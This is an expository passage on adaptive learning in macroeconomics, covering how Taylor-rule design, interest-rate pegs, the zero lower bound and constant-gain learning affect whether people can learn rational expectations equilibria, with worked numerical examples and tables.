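Here y is the output gap (the percentage by which output exceeds the level it would have if all prices were flexible), π is inflation, and i is the bank's interest rate. All three are measured from their normal values, so π = 0 means inflation is on target. The superscript e marks what people expect for the next period, and g and u are shocks to demand and to firms' costs.

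Households spend more today if they expect high incomes next period, and less if a high real interest rate, i − πᵉ, makes saving attractive. Firms may be unable to change their prices for a while, so they set them higher when they expect inflation or when demand is strong. The weight β on expected inflation is slightly below 1. The third equation is a Taylor rule, named after the economist John Taylor. His recommendation that φπ be greater than 1 is called the Taylor principle. It means that the bank raises its rate by more than one point for each extra point of inflation, so the real rate goes up and restrains spending.

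An interest-rate rule has to deliver both determinacy, meaning that the model has exactly one non-explosive rational expectations equilibrium, and E-stability, meaning that people can learn it. Consider the model y = α × yᵉ, where y is the output gap and yᵉ is the gap people expect next period. If α is 0.5, a gap of 1 today requires people to expect 2 next period, 4 the period after, and so on. Every path except y = 0 explodes, so the model is determinate. If α is 2 or −2, a gap of 1 today requires an expected gap of only 0.5 or −0.5 next period. Infinitely many paths then converge to zero, so the model is indeterminate. Determinacy therefore requires α to lie between −1 and 1, while learning requires only that α be below 1. Any determinate equilibrium in this model is therefore also learnable, but this is not guaranteed when a rule responds to past data.

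### Which Taylor rules pass both checks

In *Learning about monetary policy rules*, Bullard and Mitra (2002) started from a common finding that central banks should respond to economic news more aggressively than they appear to. They asked whether responding too aggressively could destabilize the economy, and judged stability by learning as well as determinacy.

For a rule that responds to current inflation and output, both checks come down to the same condition:

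κ(φπ − 1) + (1 − β)φy > 0

Let β = 0.99, κ = 0.1 and φy = 0.5. The condition then requires φπ to be above 0.95. The threshold is slightly below 1 because the bank also responds to output. According to the inflation equation, if inflation is permanently one point higher, output is permanently higher by (1 − β)/κ, or 0.1 per cent. The bank therefore raises its rate by φπ points in response to inflation and by another 0.05 points in response to output. The condition requires the total to exceed one point, which is the Taylor principle applied to the long run.

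The same arithmetic explains why people can learn the equilibrium. Suppose they come to expect inflation one point above target. If the bank raises its interest rate by more than one point in total, the real rate rises, spending weakens, and inflation is below their forecast, so they lower it. If the bank raises its rate by less than one point, the real rate falls, inflation is above their forecast, and they raise it further.

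Statistics arrive late, so a central bank may have to respond to last quarter's figures. Such a rule can pass a check for determinacy, meaning that it leaves a single non-explosive equilibrium, even though people cannot learn that equilibrium. With the same β and κ and s = 1, this happens when the bank responds weakly to past inflation (φπ = 0.5) but very strongly to past output (φy = 3). The strong, delayed response to output makes most paths swing more and more widely, leaving only one non-explosive equilibrium. But the bank's long-run response to one extra point of inflation is only 0.5 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.8 points, so if people overestimate average inflation, the real rate eventually falls and their estimate drifts further up.

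Rules that respond to forecasts have a different weakness, which is that they can respond too strongly. Suppose φπ = 1.5, which satisfies the Taylor principle, and φy = 2.5. When people expect output to be 1 per cent above normal next quarter, they want to spend 1 per cent more today, but the bank raises its rate by 2.5 points, which cuts spending by 2.5 per cent. Leaving inflation aside, output falls by 1.5 per cent, so α is −1.5. The model is indeterminate, and people can react to a sunspot signal that keeps reversing sign, as in the earlier example where α was −2. *Monetary Policy, Indeterminacy and Learning* (Evans and McGough, 2003) found that people can learn some of these sunspot equilibria if the signal follows a suitable pattern over time. In this example, the bank can avoid the problem by keeping φy just below 2.

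Bullard and Mitra concluded that the safest rule satisfies the Taylor principle and responds only slightly to anything besides inflation. Households in their model look one period ahead. Preston, in *Learning about monetary policy rules when long horizon expectations matter*, assumed that people plan using forecasts many periods ahead, and found that the Taylor principle still ensures convergence. But the principle may not be enough for good performance, since Athanasios Orphanides and John Williams found that a central bank may have to respond more strongly when people never stop learning.

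### Two ways to carry out the same optimal policy

A central bank could also work out the best policy first and then choose an interest-rate rule to implement it. *Expectations and the Stability Problem for Optimal Monetary Policies* (Evans and Honkapohja, 2003) showed that one seemingly natural way of choosing the rule makes the optimal equilibrium impossible to learn.

Suppose the bank dislikes squared deviations of inflation from target and of output from normal, and gives output a weight of 0.09 relative to inflation. It decides afresh each period and makes no promises about the future. With the numbers used so far, it should let output fall about 1.1 per cent below normal for every point of inflation above target. A cost shock of 1 then produces inflation of 0.9 and an output gap of −1, which is the best compromise available. If shocks last only one period, people with rational expectations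 forecast zero for both variables next period. Putting those zeros into the spending equation gives the interest rate that achieves the compromise:

i = g + u

This rule reacts only to the shocks. Under rational expectations it is consistent with the optimal outcome. But suppose people have not yet learned the equilibrium. To find the right interest rate for any beliefs they may hold, the bank has to leave πᵉ and yᵉ in the equations when it solves them. The result is

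i = 1.99πᵉ + yᵉ + g + u

In the optimal equilibrium both expectations are zero, so the two rules set identical interest rates. They differ only when people's expectations are wrong. Suppose there are no shocks this period, but people expect inflation one point above target and a zero output gap.

| Rule | Interest rate | Output gap | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts to shocks only | 0 | 1 | 1.09 |
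| Also reacts to expectations | 1.99 | −0.99 | 0.89 |

When the central bank reacts only to shocks, a rise in expected inflation lowers the real interest rate, and output and inflation exceed people's forecasts. People then revise their forecasts up, and the economy moves away from the optimum. When the bank also reacts to expectations, each point of expected inflation adds only 0.89 points to actual inflation, so inflation is lower than forecast and people learn the optimal equilibrium.

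Evans (2021), in *Theories of Learning and Economic Policy*, notes that the shock-only rule also makes the model indeterminate, so a check for determinacy would have revealed a problem. But under rational expectations, one of the many equilibria is still the optimal one, and an optimist could assume that people will coordinate on it. The learning result rules this out. It also applies to a bank that can commit to future policy, and Evans and Honkapohja showed that it still holds when the bank and the public are learning at the same time. The practical difficulty is that the bank must observe what people expect, and surveys measure expectations imperfectly.

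### Holding the interest rate fixed

A central bank that pegs its interest rate does not react to expectations at all. After the financial crisis of 2008, the US Federal Reserve held its rate near zero for about seven years, while inflation often ran below its 2 per cent target. Some economists, including John Cochrane and Stephen Williamson, argued that the Fed could bring inflation up by raising the rate and keeping it there. This view is called neo-Fisherian after Irving Fisher, whose equation sets the nominal interest rate equal to the real rate plus expected inflation. On this view, if the long-run real rate is 1 per cent, a bank that wants 2 per cent inflation should peg its rate at 3 per cent.

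Evans tests the idea in a small model that Narayana Kocherlakota introduced and Williamson also used. Inflation depends only on current output, and people know this, so they need to forecast only inflation. In actual percentages, and with numbers chosen for illustration, the market-clearing outcome is

inflation = expected inflation − 0.1 × (interest rate − expected inflation − 1)

The last bracket is the real interest rate minus its normal level of 1 per cent. Suppose inflation has been 1 per cent with a nominal interest rate of 2 per cent, and the bank now pegs the nominal rate at 3 per cent.

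Under rational expectations, the equation links this period's inflation to next period's and implies that the distance from 2 per cent shrinks by about a tenth each period, whatever the starting point. The model does not determine where inflation starts, so there are infinitely many such paths, but all of them converge to 2 per cent. Cochrane and Williamson acknowledge this indeterminacy and base their case on the convergence. The table compares the path that starts at 1 per cent with what happens if people learn by moving their forecast halfway towards the outcome.

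| Period | Inflation, rational expectations | Expected inflation, learning | Inflation, learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 1.32 | 0.78 | 0.66 |

In period 1, learners still expect inflation of 1 per cent, so the higher peg raises the real rate to 2 per cent. They spend less, and inflation drops to 0.9 per cent. They then lower their forecast, which raises the real rate again although the peg hasn't changed. Because the feedback coefficient is 1.1, forecasts that start above or below 2 per cent keep moving further from it.

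Under a Taylor rule with φπ = 1.5, the bank would respond to the same low expectations by cutting its rate to 1.5 per cent. The real rate would be 0.5 per cent, and inflation would rise to 1.05 per cent. The feedback coefficient would now be 0.95, so people would gradually learn to expect 2 per cent inflation, and the bank would reach a higher interest rate, but it has to lower the rate first.

Peter Howitt had already analysed the danger of pegging interest rates in a 1992 paper. The conclusion doesn't depend on the small model. McCallum reported in 2003 that when policy violates the Taylor principle, people can't learn any of the rational expectations equilibria, including the sunspot equilibria. Evans and McGough (2018), in *Equilibrium Selection, Observability and Backward-stable Solutions*, used the full New Keynesian model to repeat one of Cochrane's experiments, in which the interest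 rate rises to 2 per cent for five periods and then returns to zero. Of the many equilibria, Cochrane had chosen the one that stays bounded when traced back into the distant past. Evans and McGough gave learners beliefs very close to that equilibrium and let them know exactly how the announced interest rates would affect the economy. The learners had to learn only the average levels of output and inflation, but their beliefs still moved away from the equilibrium. Mariana García-Schmidt and Michael Woodford reach a similar conclusion using a model in which people reason about the announcement instead of learning from data.

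The dispute therefore depends on what people expect when the bank raises its rate. The neo-Fisherian result holds only if they raise their inflation forecasts at once because they understand where the economy is going. If they rely on experience instead, they will expect inflation to fall, as they have seen it do after a rate rise. This makes the policy risky for a bank whose public has never lived under it.

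Events after 2009 are harder to interpret. *Comment on Cochrane, "Michelson-Morley, Fisher and Occam"* (Christiano, 2017) summarises Cochrane's argument that, with interest rates almost constant, the standard model predicts that sunspots should have made the economy more volatile, yet inflation stayed stable and quiet. That stability is also hard to reconcile with the learning account, which predicts that beliefs drift under a peg. But the Federal Reserve had not promised to hold its rate at zero permanently, and began raising it in December 2015, so people who expected a normal rule to return had less reason to let their forecasts drift. Evans and McGough add that government debt and active fiscal policy, which their model omits, could change the stability results.

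### Can learning single out one path for inflation?

Cochrane's doubts about the New Keynesian model go further than interest-rate pegs. Cochrane (2011), in *Determinacy and Identification with Taylor Rules*, argued that even a rule that satisfies the Taylor principle leaves inflation undetermined. The argument had circulated since 2007 and started a long exchange with Bennett McCallum. Both used a version of the model in which prices are fully flexible and output is constant, so that the interest rate simply equals expected inflation:

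i = πᵉ

i = φπ × π + e

Here e is a policy shock, a departure the bank makes from the rule for its own reasons. If φπ is 1.5 and we ignore the shock for now, the two equations require expected inflation to be 1.5 times current inflation. One solution is zero inflation forever. Another has inflation of 1, 1.5, 2.25, 3.4 and so on without limit, and every other nonzero starting value gives a similar path.

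Economists normally discard the explosive paths and call the model determinate. Cochrane objected that nothing in economics justifies this. Some explosions in real quantities can be ruled out because nobody wants to accumulate wealth endlessly without spending it, but this reasoning doesn't rule out an explosion of prices alone. Cochrane also thought that the model contradicted the textbook account, in which the central bank raises its rate to reduce demand and bring inflation back down. In the model, a higher rate goes with higher inflation next period, so the bank seems to keep inflation on target by threatening hyperinflation if inflation ever strays.

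In *Inflation Determination with Taylor Rules*, McCallum (2008) conceded that the explosive paths satisfy every condition of the model, but argued that an equilibrium is a believable prediction only if people can learn it from data. People need accurate numbers to forecast rationally, and "they cannot be endowed with such knowledge by magic". Least-squares learning gives them unlimited data, an economy that doesn't change, and the right equation to estimate. If they can't learn an equilibrium even under these favorable conditions, it is unlikely to occur. McCallum presented this test as a necessary condition, not as a description of how people actually learn.

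The zero-inflation equilibrium passes the test. For given expectations, inflation is πᵉ/1.5, so the feedback coefficient is 0.67. The explosive paths fail it. Suppose people believe that inflation grows by a factor of 1.4 each period instead of 1.5, and apply this to the inflation they see today. Then the interest rate must equal 1.4 times current inflation because of their forecast and 1.5 times current inflation because of the rule. Both can hold only if inflation is zero. Inflation therefore explodes only if people have the growth factor exactly right. Otherwise they observe zero inflation, which gives them no reason to expect growth.

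### The unseen policy shock

Cochrane (2009), in *Can learnability save new-Keynesian models?*, replied that McCallum had given people information they don't have. In McCallum's account they learn how inflation responds to the policy shock e, but nobody outside the bank sees e. They could calculate it from the interest rate and inflation if they knew φπ, but they can't learn φπ in the non-explosive equilibrium. Suppose φπ is 1.5 and half of each shock carries over to the next period. Then inflation in this equilibrium equals −e, and the interest rate is 1.5π − π = 0.5π. Anyone who compares interest rates with inflation will see the rate rise by half a point per point of inflation, and may conclude that the bank violates the Taylor principle. On an explosive path, people can clearly learn φπ from the growth of inflation. Cochrane concluded that McCallum had the result backwards, at least for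 a single person trying to learn in an economy already on one of these paths.

Cochrane added that correct forecasts would not be enough for people to know that inflation must be at its target today. They would also have to know that any other value would put inflation on an explosive path. Even if those paths were "unlearnable", he doubted that anyone on Wall Street would fear moving to one.

McCallum (2012), in *Determinacy, Learnability, Plausibility, and the Role of Money in New Keynesian Models*, answered that people don't need to know φπ. They only need to forecast inflation, which they can do with a regression on past inflation, because past inflation already contains the predictable part of the shock. The bank also doesn't threaten anybody. It follows one rule in all circumstances, and when prices are sticky, a higher rate reduces demand in the ordinary way.

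Evans and McGough settled the mathematical question about unseen shocks in favour of McCallum's conclusion, though Cochrane had found a gap in the original argument. They assumed that people forecast from past inflation alone, with any number of lags. The explosive solution passes the E-stability test if people use exactly two lags, but fails once they include a third. The non-explosive solution passes with any number of lags as long as the feedback coefficient is below 1, which the Taylor principle guarantees here.

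Evans and McGough also answered Cochrane's complaint that no mechanism moves inflation to the standard value, writing that "Threats by the Fed are neither made nor needed". Under learning, people act on a forecast of inflation. If they expect less inflation, the real return on saving looks higher, so they try to buy fewer goods and prices weaken. The central bank, following its rule, then lowers the interest rate until people are willing to buy what is available. Each forecast leads to a single inflation rate, and people revise their forecast afterwards.

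Cochrane's point about measuring φπ still matters for researchers. Several well-known studies estimated Taylor rules and concluded that the Federal Reserve violated the Taylor principle in the 1970s and satisfied it after about 1980. But if the economy is in the non-explosive equilibrium throughout, such regressions may not measure φπ at all. McCallum largely accepted this criticism, though he thought richer models might supply the missing information. According to Evans and McGough, the problem is smaller if the public is still learning, because people's forecast errors then move inflation in ways that let an outside statistician estimate φπ.

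Minford and Srinivasan raise another objection in *Can the Learnability Criterion Ensure Determinacy in New Keynesian Models?* They agree that people can learn only the non-explosive solution, but argue that once people understand the model, they must also understand that it has explosive solutions, so the original problem returns. This objection is serious if learning ends with everyone knowing the full model. But the people in McCallum's argument learn only a forecasting equation that works, and have no list of other equilibria to choose from.

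McCallum's defence therefore has a drawback for anyone who wants to keep rational expectations as the starting assumption. If people know the whole model from the outset, Cochrane's many inflation paths remain, as McCallum admitted. If they arrive at rational expectations by learning, the standard prediction still holds, but for a different reason than in the standard model. The bank's response to inflation corrects people's mistakes, and the argument doesn't need to rule out explosive inflation.

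## How fast people learn, and policy at zero interest rates

If people reach rational expectations by learning, it matters how long they take. The convergence proofs assume unlimited time and an economy that never changes, but central banks revise their rules and most recessions end within a few years. When the economy keeps changing, as Xavier Vives wrote in 1993, "'slow' convergence may mean no convergence". In *Slow Learning*, Christiano, Eichenbaum and Johannsen (2026) found that beliefs in realistic versions of the New Keynesian model approach rational expectations so slowly that policy advice based on rational expectations can be badly wrong.

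### How feedback slows learning

When suppliers in the crop market average past prices, their forecast error is multiplied by 1 − (1 − α)/n in season n. For large n, n^(α−1) shrinks by almost exactly the same factor from one season to the next, so the error after t seasons is roughly proportional to t^(α−1).

Christiano and colleagues proved a similar result for a large class of models in which people learn several things at once. Their number b takes the place of α. It is the feedback coefficient for whichever combination of beliefs corrects itself most slowly, and E-stability requires it to be below 1. Errors in beliefs then shrink like t^(b−1). To close two thirds of the gap between initial beliefs and rational expectations, t^(b−1) has to fall to 1/3, which takes

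t = (1/3)^(1/(b−1)) periods.

If b is 0.5, this is 3², or 9 periods. If b is 0.8, it is 3⁵, or 243 periods, and if b is 0.9, it is 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 periods.

The time rises so steeply because people see only a small part of their mistake and give each new error less weight over time. Suppose b is 0.8 and people expect inflation to be one point too high. Actual inflation then comes out 0.8 points too high, so they see a forecast error of only 0.2 points. By the hundredth quarter they give each new error a weight of only 1/100, so they correct 0.2 per cent of their mistake that quarter. Early progress is much faster, with half of the error gone after 32 quarters, but removing half of what remains takes until quarter 1,024.

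These formulas leave out random shocks, which also limit how fast people learn. Even without feedback, an average of noisy data approaches the true value only at the rate t^(−1/2), so once b is below one half, lowering it further doesn't speed up learning much.

### Why sticky wages matter

To find realistic values of b, Christiano and colleagues used a New Keynesian model in which firms and unions can each reset their prices or wages in only 15 per cent of quarters. The central bank raises its interest rate by 1.5 points for each point of inflation and by 0.25 points for each per cent that output is above normal. People have to learn the average levels of consumption, inflation and real wages.

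| Version of the model | b | Quarters to close two thirds of the gap, formula | Same, simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticky wages and prices | 0.84 | 881 | 2,343 |
| Sticky prices, flexible wages | 0.26 | 5 | 6 |
| Sticky wages, flexible prices | 0.81 | 373 | 980 |
| Response to inflation raised to 2.5 | 0.55 | 12 | 24 |
| Response to inflation cut to 1.01 | 0.97 | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | over 1 million |
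| Response to output halved | 0.71 | 42 | 101 |

In the main version, people need 220 years by the formula and almost 600 in the simulation. The figures differ because the formula gives only the rate at which the error shrinks and ignores any constant multiplying it. When b is this high, a constant of 1.17 is enough to turn 881 quarters into 2,343. The exact figures therefore mean little, but the differences between the rows are too large to come from such a constant.

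The errors that take longest to disappear are those in which people overestimate future inflation and underestimate future consumption. When wages are flexible, households that expect to be poorer want to work more, which lowers wages and therefore firms' costs. Inflation then comes out well below what people expected, so they soon revise their beliefs.

Sticky wages weaken this correction. A union that expects high inflation knows that it may be unable to change its wage for years, so it asks for more now. This raises firms' costs, so they raise their prices, which produces much of the inflation that the union expected. Sticky prices alone have a similar effect, since firms also raise prices in advance, but the table shows that this effect is much weaker.

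A central bank can speed up learning by responding more strongly to inflation, which makes expected inflation less self-fulfilling. Responding to output slows learning. When people expect high inflation and low consumption together, weak spending leads the bank to hold its rate down when a higher rate is needed to control inflation. This is another reason to respond only slightly to output, as Bullard and Mitra recommended.

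The same pattern appears in a larger model with investment, consumption habits and parameters estimated from data. In that model b is 0.89, and by the formula it takes about 33,000 quarters to close two thirds of the gap. With flexible wages it takes 22 quarters. Removing habits or the costs of adjusting investment hardly changes the speed.

### Government spending when interest rates are zero

Slow learning matters most at the zero lower bound, the point below which a central bank cannot, or will not, cut its interest rate. Under rational expectations, government spending has unusually large effects at this bound. Christiano and colleagues compared these effects with and without learning in a version of the model with flexible wages and costly price changes.

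In their experiment, households suddenly want to save more, and the central bank cuts its rate to zero. Each quarter there is an 80 per cent chance that the slump continues, so it lasts five quarters on average. Everyone knows that the economy will return to normal afterwards. While the slump lasts, the government buys 5 per cent more than usual. They measure the multiplier, which is how much output rises for each extra unit of government purchases.

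Let normal output be 100, of which households consume 80 and the government buys 20. Under rational expectations and without extra government purchases, consumption drops at once to 74 and prices fall at an annual rate of 6.6 per cent. With a nominal interest rate of zero, the real rate equals the expected rate of deflation. People see an 80 per cent chance of another quarter like this one and a 20 per cent chance of stable prices, so the real rate is about 5.3 per cent, which is very high for a slump.

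Now the government buys 21 instead of 20. The extra demand raises firms' costs, so prices fall more slowly. People foresee that this will continue for as long as the slump does, so they expect less deflation and the real rate falls. Households then spend more, which slows deflation further. In the new equilibrium, prices fall by only 3 per cent a year, the real rate is about 2.4 per cent and consumption is 77. The extra unit of purchases has raised output by almost four units (the multiplier is 3.95 with unrounded figures).

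Learners enter the slump with beliefs formed in normal times, so they don't expect much deflation. The real rate rises less than under rational expectations, and consumption and inflation fall far less. When the government buys more, output rises directly, but the small effect on inflation barely changes the averages people use to forecast, so the real rate and consumption hardly move. The multiplier stays close to 1 for all 20 quarters of the simulation. A promise to keep interest rates at zero for longer also has little effect, because it too works through expected inflation.

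This model has a second rational expectations equilibrium at the zero lower bound, in which prices fall by about 36 per cent a year and the multiplier is −0.17. People can't learn this second equilibrium, so the test of learnability favours the one with the large multiplier. But b is 0.92 in the large-multiplier equilibrium, compared with 0.33 in normal times, because the bank no longer responds when people expect lower inflation. People would take 1.7 million quarters to close two thirds of the gap, according to the formula, and the slump lasts about five quarters, so even the learnable equilibrium is a poor prediction of what happens during the slump.

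People's beliefs after 2008 give this argument some support. In *Comments on the Zero Lower Bound*, Eichenbaum points out that the private sector and policymakers both systematically underestimated how severe the recession would be and how long interest rates would stay at zero. Eichenbaum concludes that economists shouldn't rely on strong forms of rational expectations to analyse rare events. A single episode can't show whether people were learning slowly or were unlucky, but the rational expectations multiplier depends on people understanding an unfamiliar slump from its first quarter.

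### How much depends on the assumptions

Learning takes centuries in these cases largely because the gain declines. If people gave the newest error a constant weight of 5 per cent, each quarter would remove 0.05 × (1 − b) of the remaining error. With b at 0.84, they would close two thirds of the gap in about 137 quarters, or 34 years. That is far less than 220 years, but still too long for most policy questions. At the zero lower bound, Christiano and colleagues partly allow for faster learning by assuming that the shock makes people very unsure of their old beliefs. People start with a gain of one half, and their beliefs move quickly at first but are still far from rational expectations after five years.

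People in these models also have less to learn than real people do. In the model with sticky wages, they already know how the economy responds to past wages and prices, and are unsure only about averages. If they had to learn those responses too, they would probably not learn faster, because b depends on the beliefs that are slowest to correct.

A more basic objection is that people in the standard version, like the suppliers in the crop market, act as if their current beliefs were final. Christiano and colleagues therefore also solved the model at the zero lower bound for people who look at current data before deciding and take into account that future data will change their minds. Inflation and consumption fall somewhat further at first than in the standard version, because people notice the slump sooner, but both stay far from their rational expectations paths. The multiplier close to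 1 comes from this version. Even these people treat average inflation as a fixed number to be discovered, and don't realise that it depends on what everyone is learning.

The results are more sensitive to how far ahead people plan. In the versions above, households and firms plan for the whole future. Many learning models assume instead that people forecast only one period ahead, so current spending follows next period's expected spending almost one for one. With sticky prices and flexible wages, this assumption raises b from 0.26 to 0.95. Learning is slow even without sticky wages in this case, so the importance of sticky wages depends on people planning far ahead.

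### When pessimism feeds on itself

People in the spending experiment know that the slump will end, and this knowledge limits how far their beliefs can fulfil themselves. Without it, beliefs may never recover. The small inflation model used earlier for interest-rate pegs shows why:

inflation = expected inflation − 0.1 × (interest rate − expected inflation − 1)

Suppose the central bank aims for 2 per cent inflation and sets its interest rate at 3 per cent plus 1.5 times the gap between expected inflation and the target, but never below zero.

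| Expected inflation | Interest rate | Real interest rate | Actual inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.05 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.45 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | −1.55 |
| −3 | 0 | 3 | −3.2 |

A second equilibrium, besides the target, lies at −1 per cent inflation, where the interest rate is zero and deflation keeps the real rate at its normal level. Jess Benhabib, Stephanie Schmitt-Grohé and Martín Uribe showed in 2001 that a Taylor rule combined with a lower bound on the interest rate generally produces two equilibria of this kind. If people expect slightly less deflation than 1 per cent, inflation exceeds their forecast, and they raise their forecasts until inflation returns to the target. If they expect more deflation than that, the real rate is too high, prices fall faster than they expected, and their forecasts keep falling.

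At a zero interest rate, the feedback coefficient is 1.1, as it was under the peg. If people knew that each quarter had a 20 per cent chance of ending the slump and restoring normal inflation, only 80 per cent of their expectation would depend on their beliefs about the slump, so the coefficient would fall to 0.88 and the spiral would disappear. This is why Christiano and colleagues find slow convergence at the zero lower bound, while other learning models do not converge there.

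*Liquidity Traps, Learning and Stagnation* (Evans, Guse and Honkapohja, 2007) studies the spiral in a full New Keynesian model. In one simulation, the inflation target is 2 per cent and the second equilibrium is at −2.5 per cent. A loss of confidence cuts expected inflation to 1 per cent and expected consumption by 8 per cent. Although expected inflation is still positive, the fall in spending is just large enough to start a deflationary spiral under the normal policy rules.

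Cutting interest rates aggressively makes the spiral less likely but can't always prevent it. Evans and colleagues recommend a floor under inflation, say at zero. When inflation threatens to fall below the floor, the central bank cuts its rate, and if that isn't enough, the government increases its purchases enough to hold the floor. This spending works by keeping actual inflation up, so that people never learn to expect deflation, and it doesn't need a large multiplier. In the simulation just described, lower interest rates are enough if the policy is already in place when confidence falls. A floor under output fails because prices can keep falling while government spending replaces more and more private consumption.

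The proofs cover economies in which changing prices costs little, and the rest of the evidence is numerical. *Liquidity Traps and Expectation Dynamics* (Benhabib, Evans and Honkapohja, 2012) shows similar deflationary paths when people plan over an infinite horizon. In *Expectations, Stagnation, and Fiscal Policy* (Evans, Honkapohja and Mitra, 2022), the decline eventually ends in a third equilibrium with very low output, and escaping it may require a large fiscal stimulus.

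### Can people learn to live with deflation?

In these models people never settle at the equilibrium with mild deflation. Arifovic, Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe (2018), in *Learning to live in a liquidity trap*, reached the opposite conclusion by changing how people learn. Their economy has 300 people, each with their own beliefs about output and inflation. Every quarter some people swap parts of their beliefs, and some change theirs at random. Then pairs of people compare how well their beliefs would have forecast past data, and the person whose beliefs did worse adopts the other's.

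The economy spends its first 100 quarters in the low-inflation equilibrium, where prices fall by about 4 per cent a year. The simulation then scatters everyone's beliefs and runs for another 1,000 quarters. In 1,000 such runs, beliefs returned to near that equilibrium. They did so even when the simulation set everyone's beliefs to match the inflation target. Random changes soon led some people to expect deflation, and this belief spread because it fitted the long record of falling prices better. An economy with a history of inflation on target returned to the target in the same way.

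The two kinds of learning respond differently to a sudden change in beliefs. Under least squares, a belief is itself a summary of past data, so if something shifts it, people have no separate record to correct it against. In the model of Arifovic and colleagues, people still have that record and keep judging beliefs against it. This corrects beliefs only if people remember the distant past. When recent forecast errors keep a constant weight, the low-inflation equilibrium can become impossible to learn.

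A thousand quarters may also be too short to reveal a slow drift. With the parameters of Arifovic and colleagues, the feedback coefficient at a zero interest rate is about 1.1. At that value, an error present after 100 quarters would grow by only about 27 per cent over the next 1,000, even under least squares. The two models have different eventual outcomes, but their responses to a small disturbance after a long period of deflation could look alike for centuries.

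Japan had long periods of inflation below target from the 1990s onwards, but prices did not fall faster and faster. This looks more like a stable low-inflation state that people can learn to expect than an unchecked spiral. But Japan's policymakers also responded, and Evans and colleagues found that a government can create such a state by accident. If it steps in only once inflation is below the second equilibrium, people learn to expect inflation at the level where it steps in, and inflation stays there.

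*Social Learning and Monetary Policy at the Effective Lower Bound* (Arifovic, Grimaud and colleagues, 2025) uses a related model to explain why inflation fell so little after the 2008 crisis and then stayed low during the recovery. In the model, expectations can drift from the central bank's target and settle on a lower path for a long time. The bank can reduce the damage by announcing its target or its own inflation forecasts, which gives people something besides past data to learn from.

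## Learning that never stops: inflation, hyperinflation and mistaken models

Least-squares learners give each new observation less weight than the one before, which makes sense only if the economy never changes. People who suspect it does have good reason to discount old data. Suppliers in the crop market, for example, might worry that buyers' tastes have shifted or that a new seed has permanently lowered costs. Economists usually model such people with a constant gain. At a gain of 0.1, the latest price gets 10 per cent of the weight in the forecast, the one before it 9 per cent, the one before that 8.1 per cent, and so on. These forecasters adapt sooner after a real change, but their beliefs never settle, because each new shock moves them as much as the first one did.

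### How much volatility a constant gain adds

Take the market price = μ + α × expected price + shock, and let people forecast with a discounted average of past prices, which in this simple case amounts to adaptive expectations. Call the gain γ, and let d be the gap between their forecast and the equilibrium price. The price then misses the equilibrium by αd plus the shock, and when people update their forecast the gap becomes

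new d = (1 − γ(1 − α)) × old d + γ × shock.

In the long run, the variance of d is the same before and after the update. If the shocks are independent with variance σ², this requires

variance of d = (1 − γ(1 − α))² × variance of d + γ²σ²,

which gives

variance of d = γσ² / ((1 − α)(2 − γ(1 − α))).

The variance of the price is σ² plus α² times this. Under rational expectations it would be just σ², so learning raises it by the fraction

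α²γ / ((1 − α)(2 − γ(1 − α))).

The last column of the table gives the extra variance of people's forecast errors compared with those of an outsider who knew the market equation and everybody's current beliefs.

| α | Gain | Extra variance of the price | Extra variance of forecast errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 41% | 0.5% |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 16% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| −1.2 | 0.1 | 3.7% | 12% |

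When α is 0.9, a forecast that is one unit too high misses by only 0.1, so people correct it slowly and later mistakes add to it. When α is −1.2, the same forecast misses by 2.2, and people correct it quickly. Stock prices are an obvious place to look for this pattern, and Evans reports it in simulations of a simple asset-pricing model, where excess volatility grows with the gain and as α approaches 1.

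With α at 0.9, everyone's learning together makes the price 41 per cent more variable than under rational expectations. Yet people's forecasts are almost as good as anyone's could be, so nobody has much to gain from forecasting differently.

(The formula requires γ(1 − α) to be below 2. At a gain of 1, this is the familiar limit of −1 for naive forecasts, but at a gain of 0.1, α can be almost as low as −19.)

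### Why a central bank should respond more strongly to inflation

Orphanides and Williams (2004), in *Imperfect Knowledge, Inflation Expectations, and Monetary Policy*, asked what a central bank should do when the public learns in this way. Each period in their model is half a year, and in the main version

next inflation = 0.75 × expected inflation + 0.25 × current inflation + 0.25 × output gap + shock.

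The bank uses its interest rate to set the output gap at −θ times the distance of inflation from target, apart from a random error. Under rational expectations, a share 1 − θ of any deviation from target then remains after half a year. People in the model don't know this share, so they estimate it by regressing inflation on its previous value and a constant. Their gains range from 0.025, which is roughly equivalent to using the last 40 years of data, to 0.075, which is roughly equivalent to using the last 13.

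If people believe that a share c of any deviation persists, the share that does persist is 0.75c + 0.25(1 − θ). When θ is 0.1, the rational expectations value is 0.9. But if people conclude from a run of bad luck that inflation never comes down by itself (c = 1), the actual share rises to 0.975, and their experience gives them very little reason to change their minds.

Orphanides and Williams simulated a series of inflationary shocks like those of the 1970s, starting at 2 percentage points and fading over eight periods. They used a gain of 0.05 and averaged the results over 1,000 runs. Under rational expectations, the three values of θ are the best choices for a central bank that cares almost only about output, one that weighs output and inflation equally, and one that cares only about inflation.

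| θ | Inflation under rational expectations | Inflation under learning | Rise in the target people infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Rises about 4.5 points above target, still 1 point above after 20 periods | Stuck more than 8 points above target | 5 points |
| 0.6 | Rises at most 2.5 points, back on target within 10 periods | Slightly higher peak, much slower return | 0.5 points |
| 1.0 | Rises at most 2.5 points, back on target within 10 periods | Little different | 0.3 points |

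The bank with θ = 0.1 wants to avoid a recession, but under learning it gets high inflation while output stays well below normal. Its gentle response would have worked if people had known that inflation would eventually return to target.

For a bank that weighs output and inflation equally, the best θ rises from 0.6 under rational expectations to 0.75 at a gain of 0.05. If expected inflation has a weight of 0.9 instead of 0.75, the bank should never choose a θ below 0.6, even if it cares mostly about output. A bank that cares about output loses little by acting as if inflation were its main concern, but it can lose a great deal by using the weaker response that is best under rational expectations. Announcing the inflation target helps because people then have one less thing to estimate, but the bank should still respond more strongly than under rational expectations unless it cares only about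 inflation.

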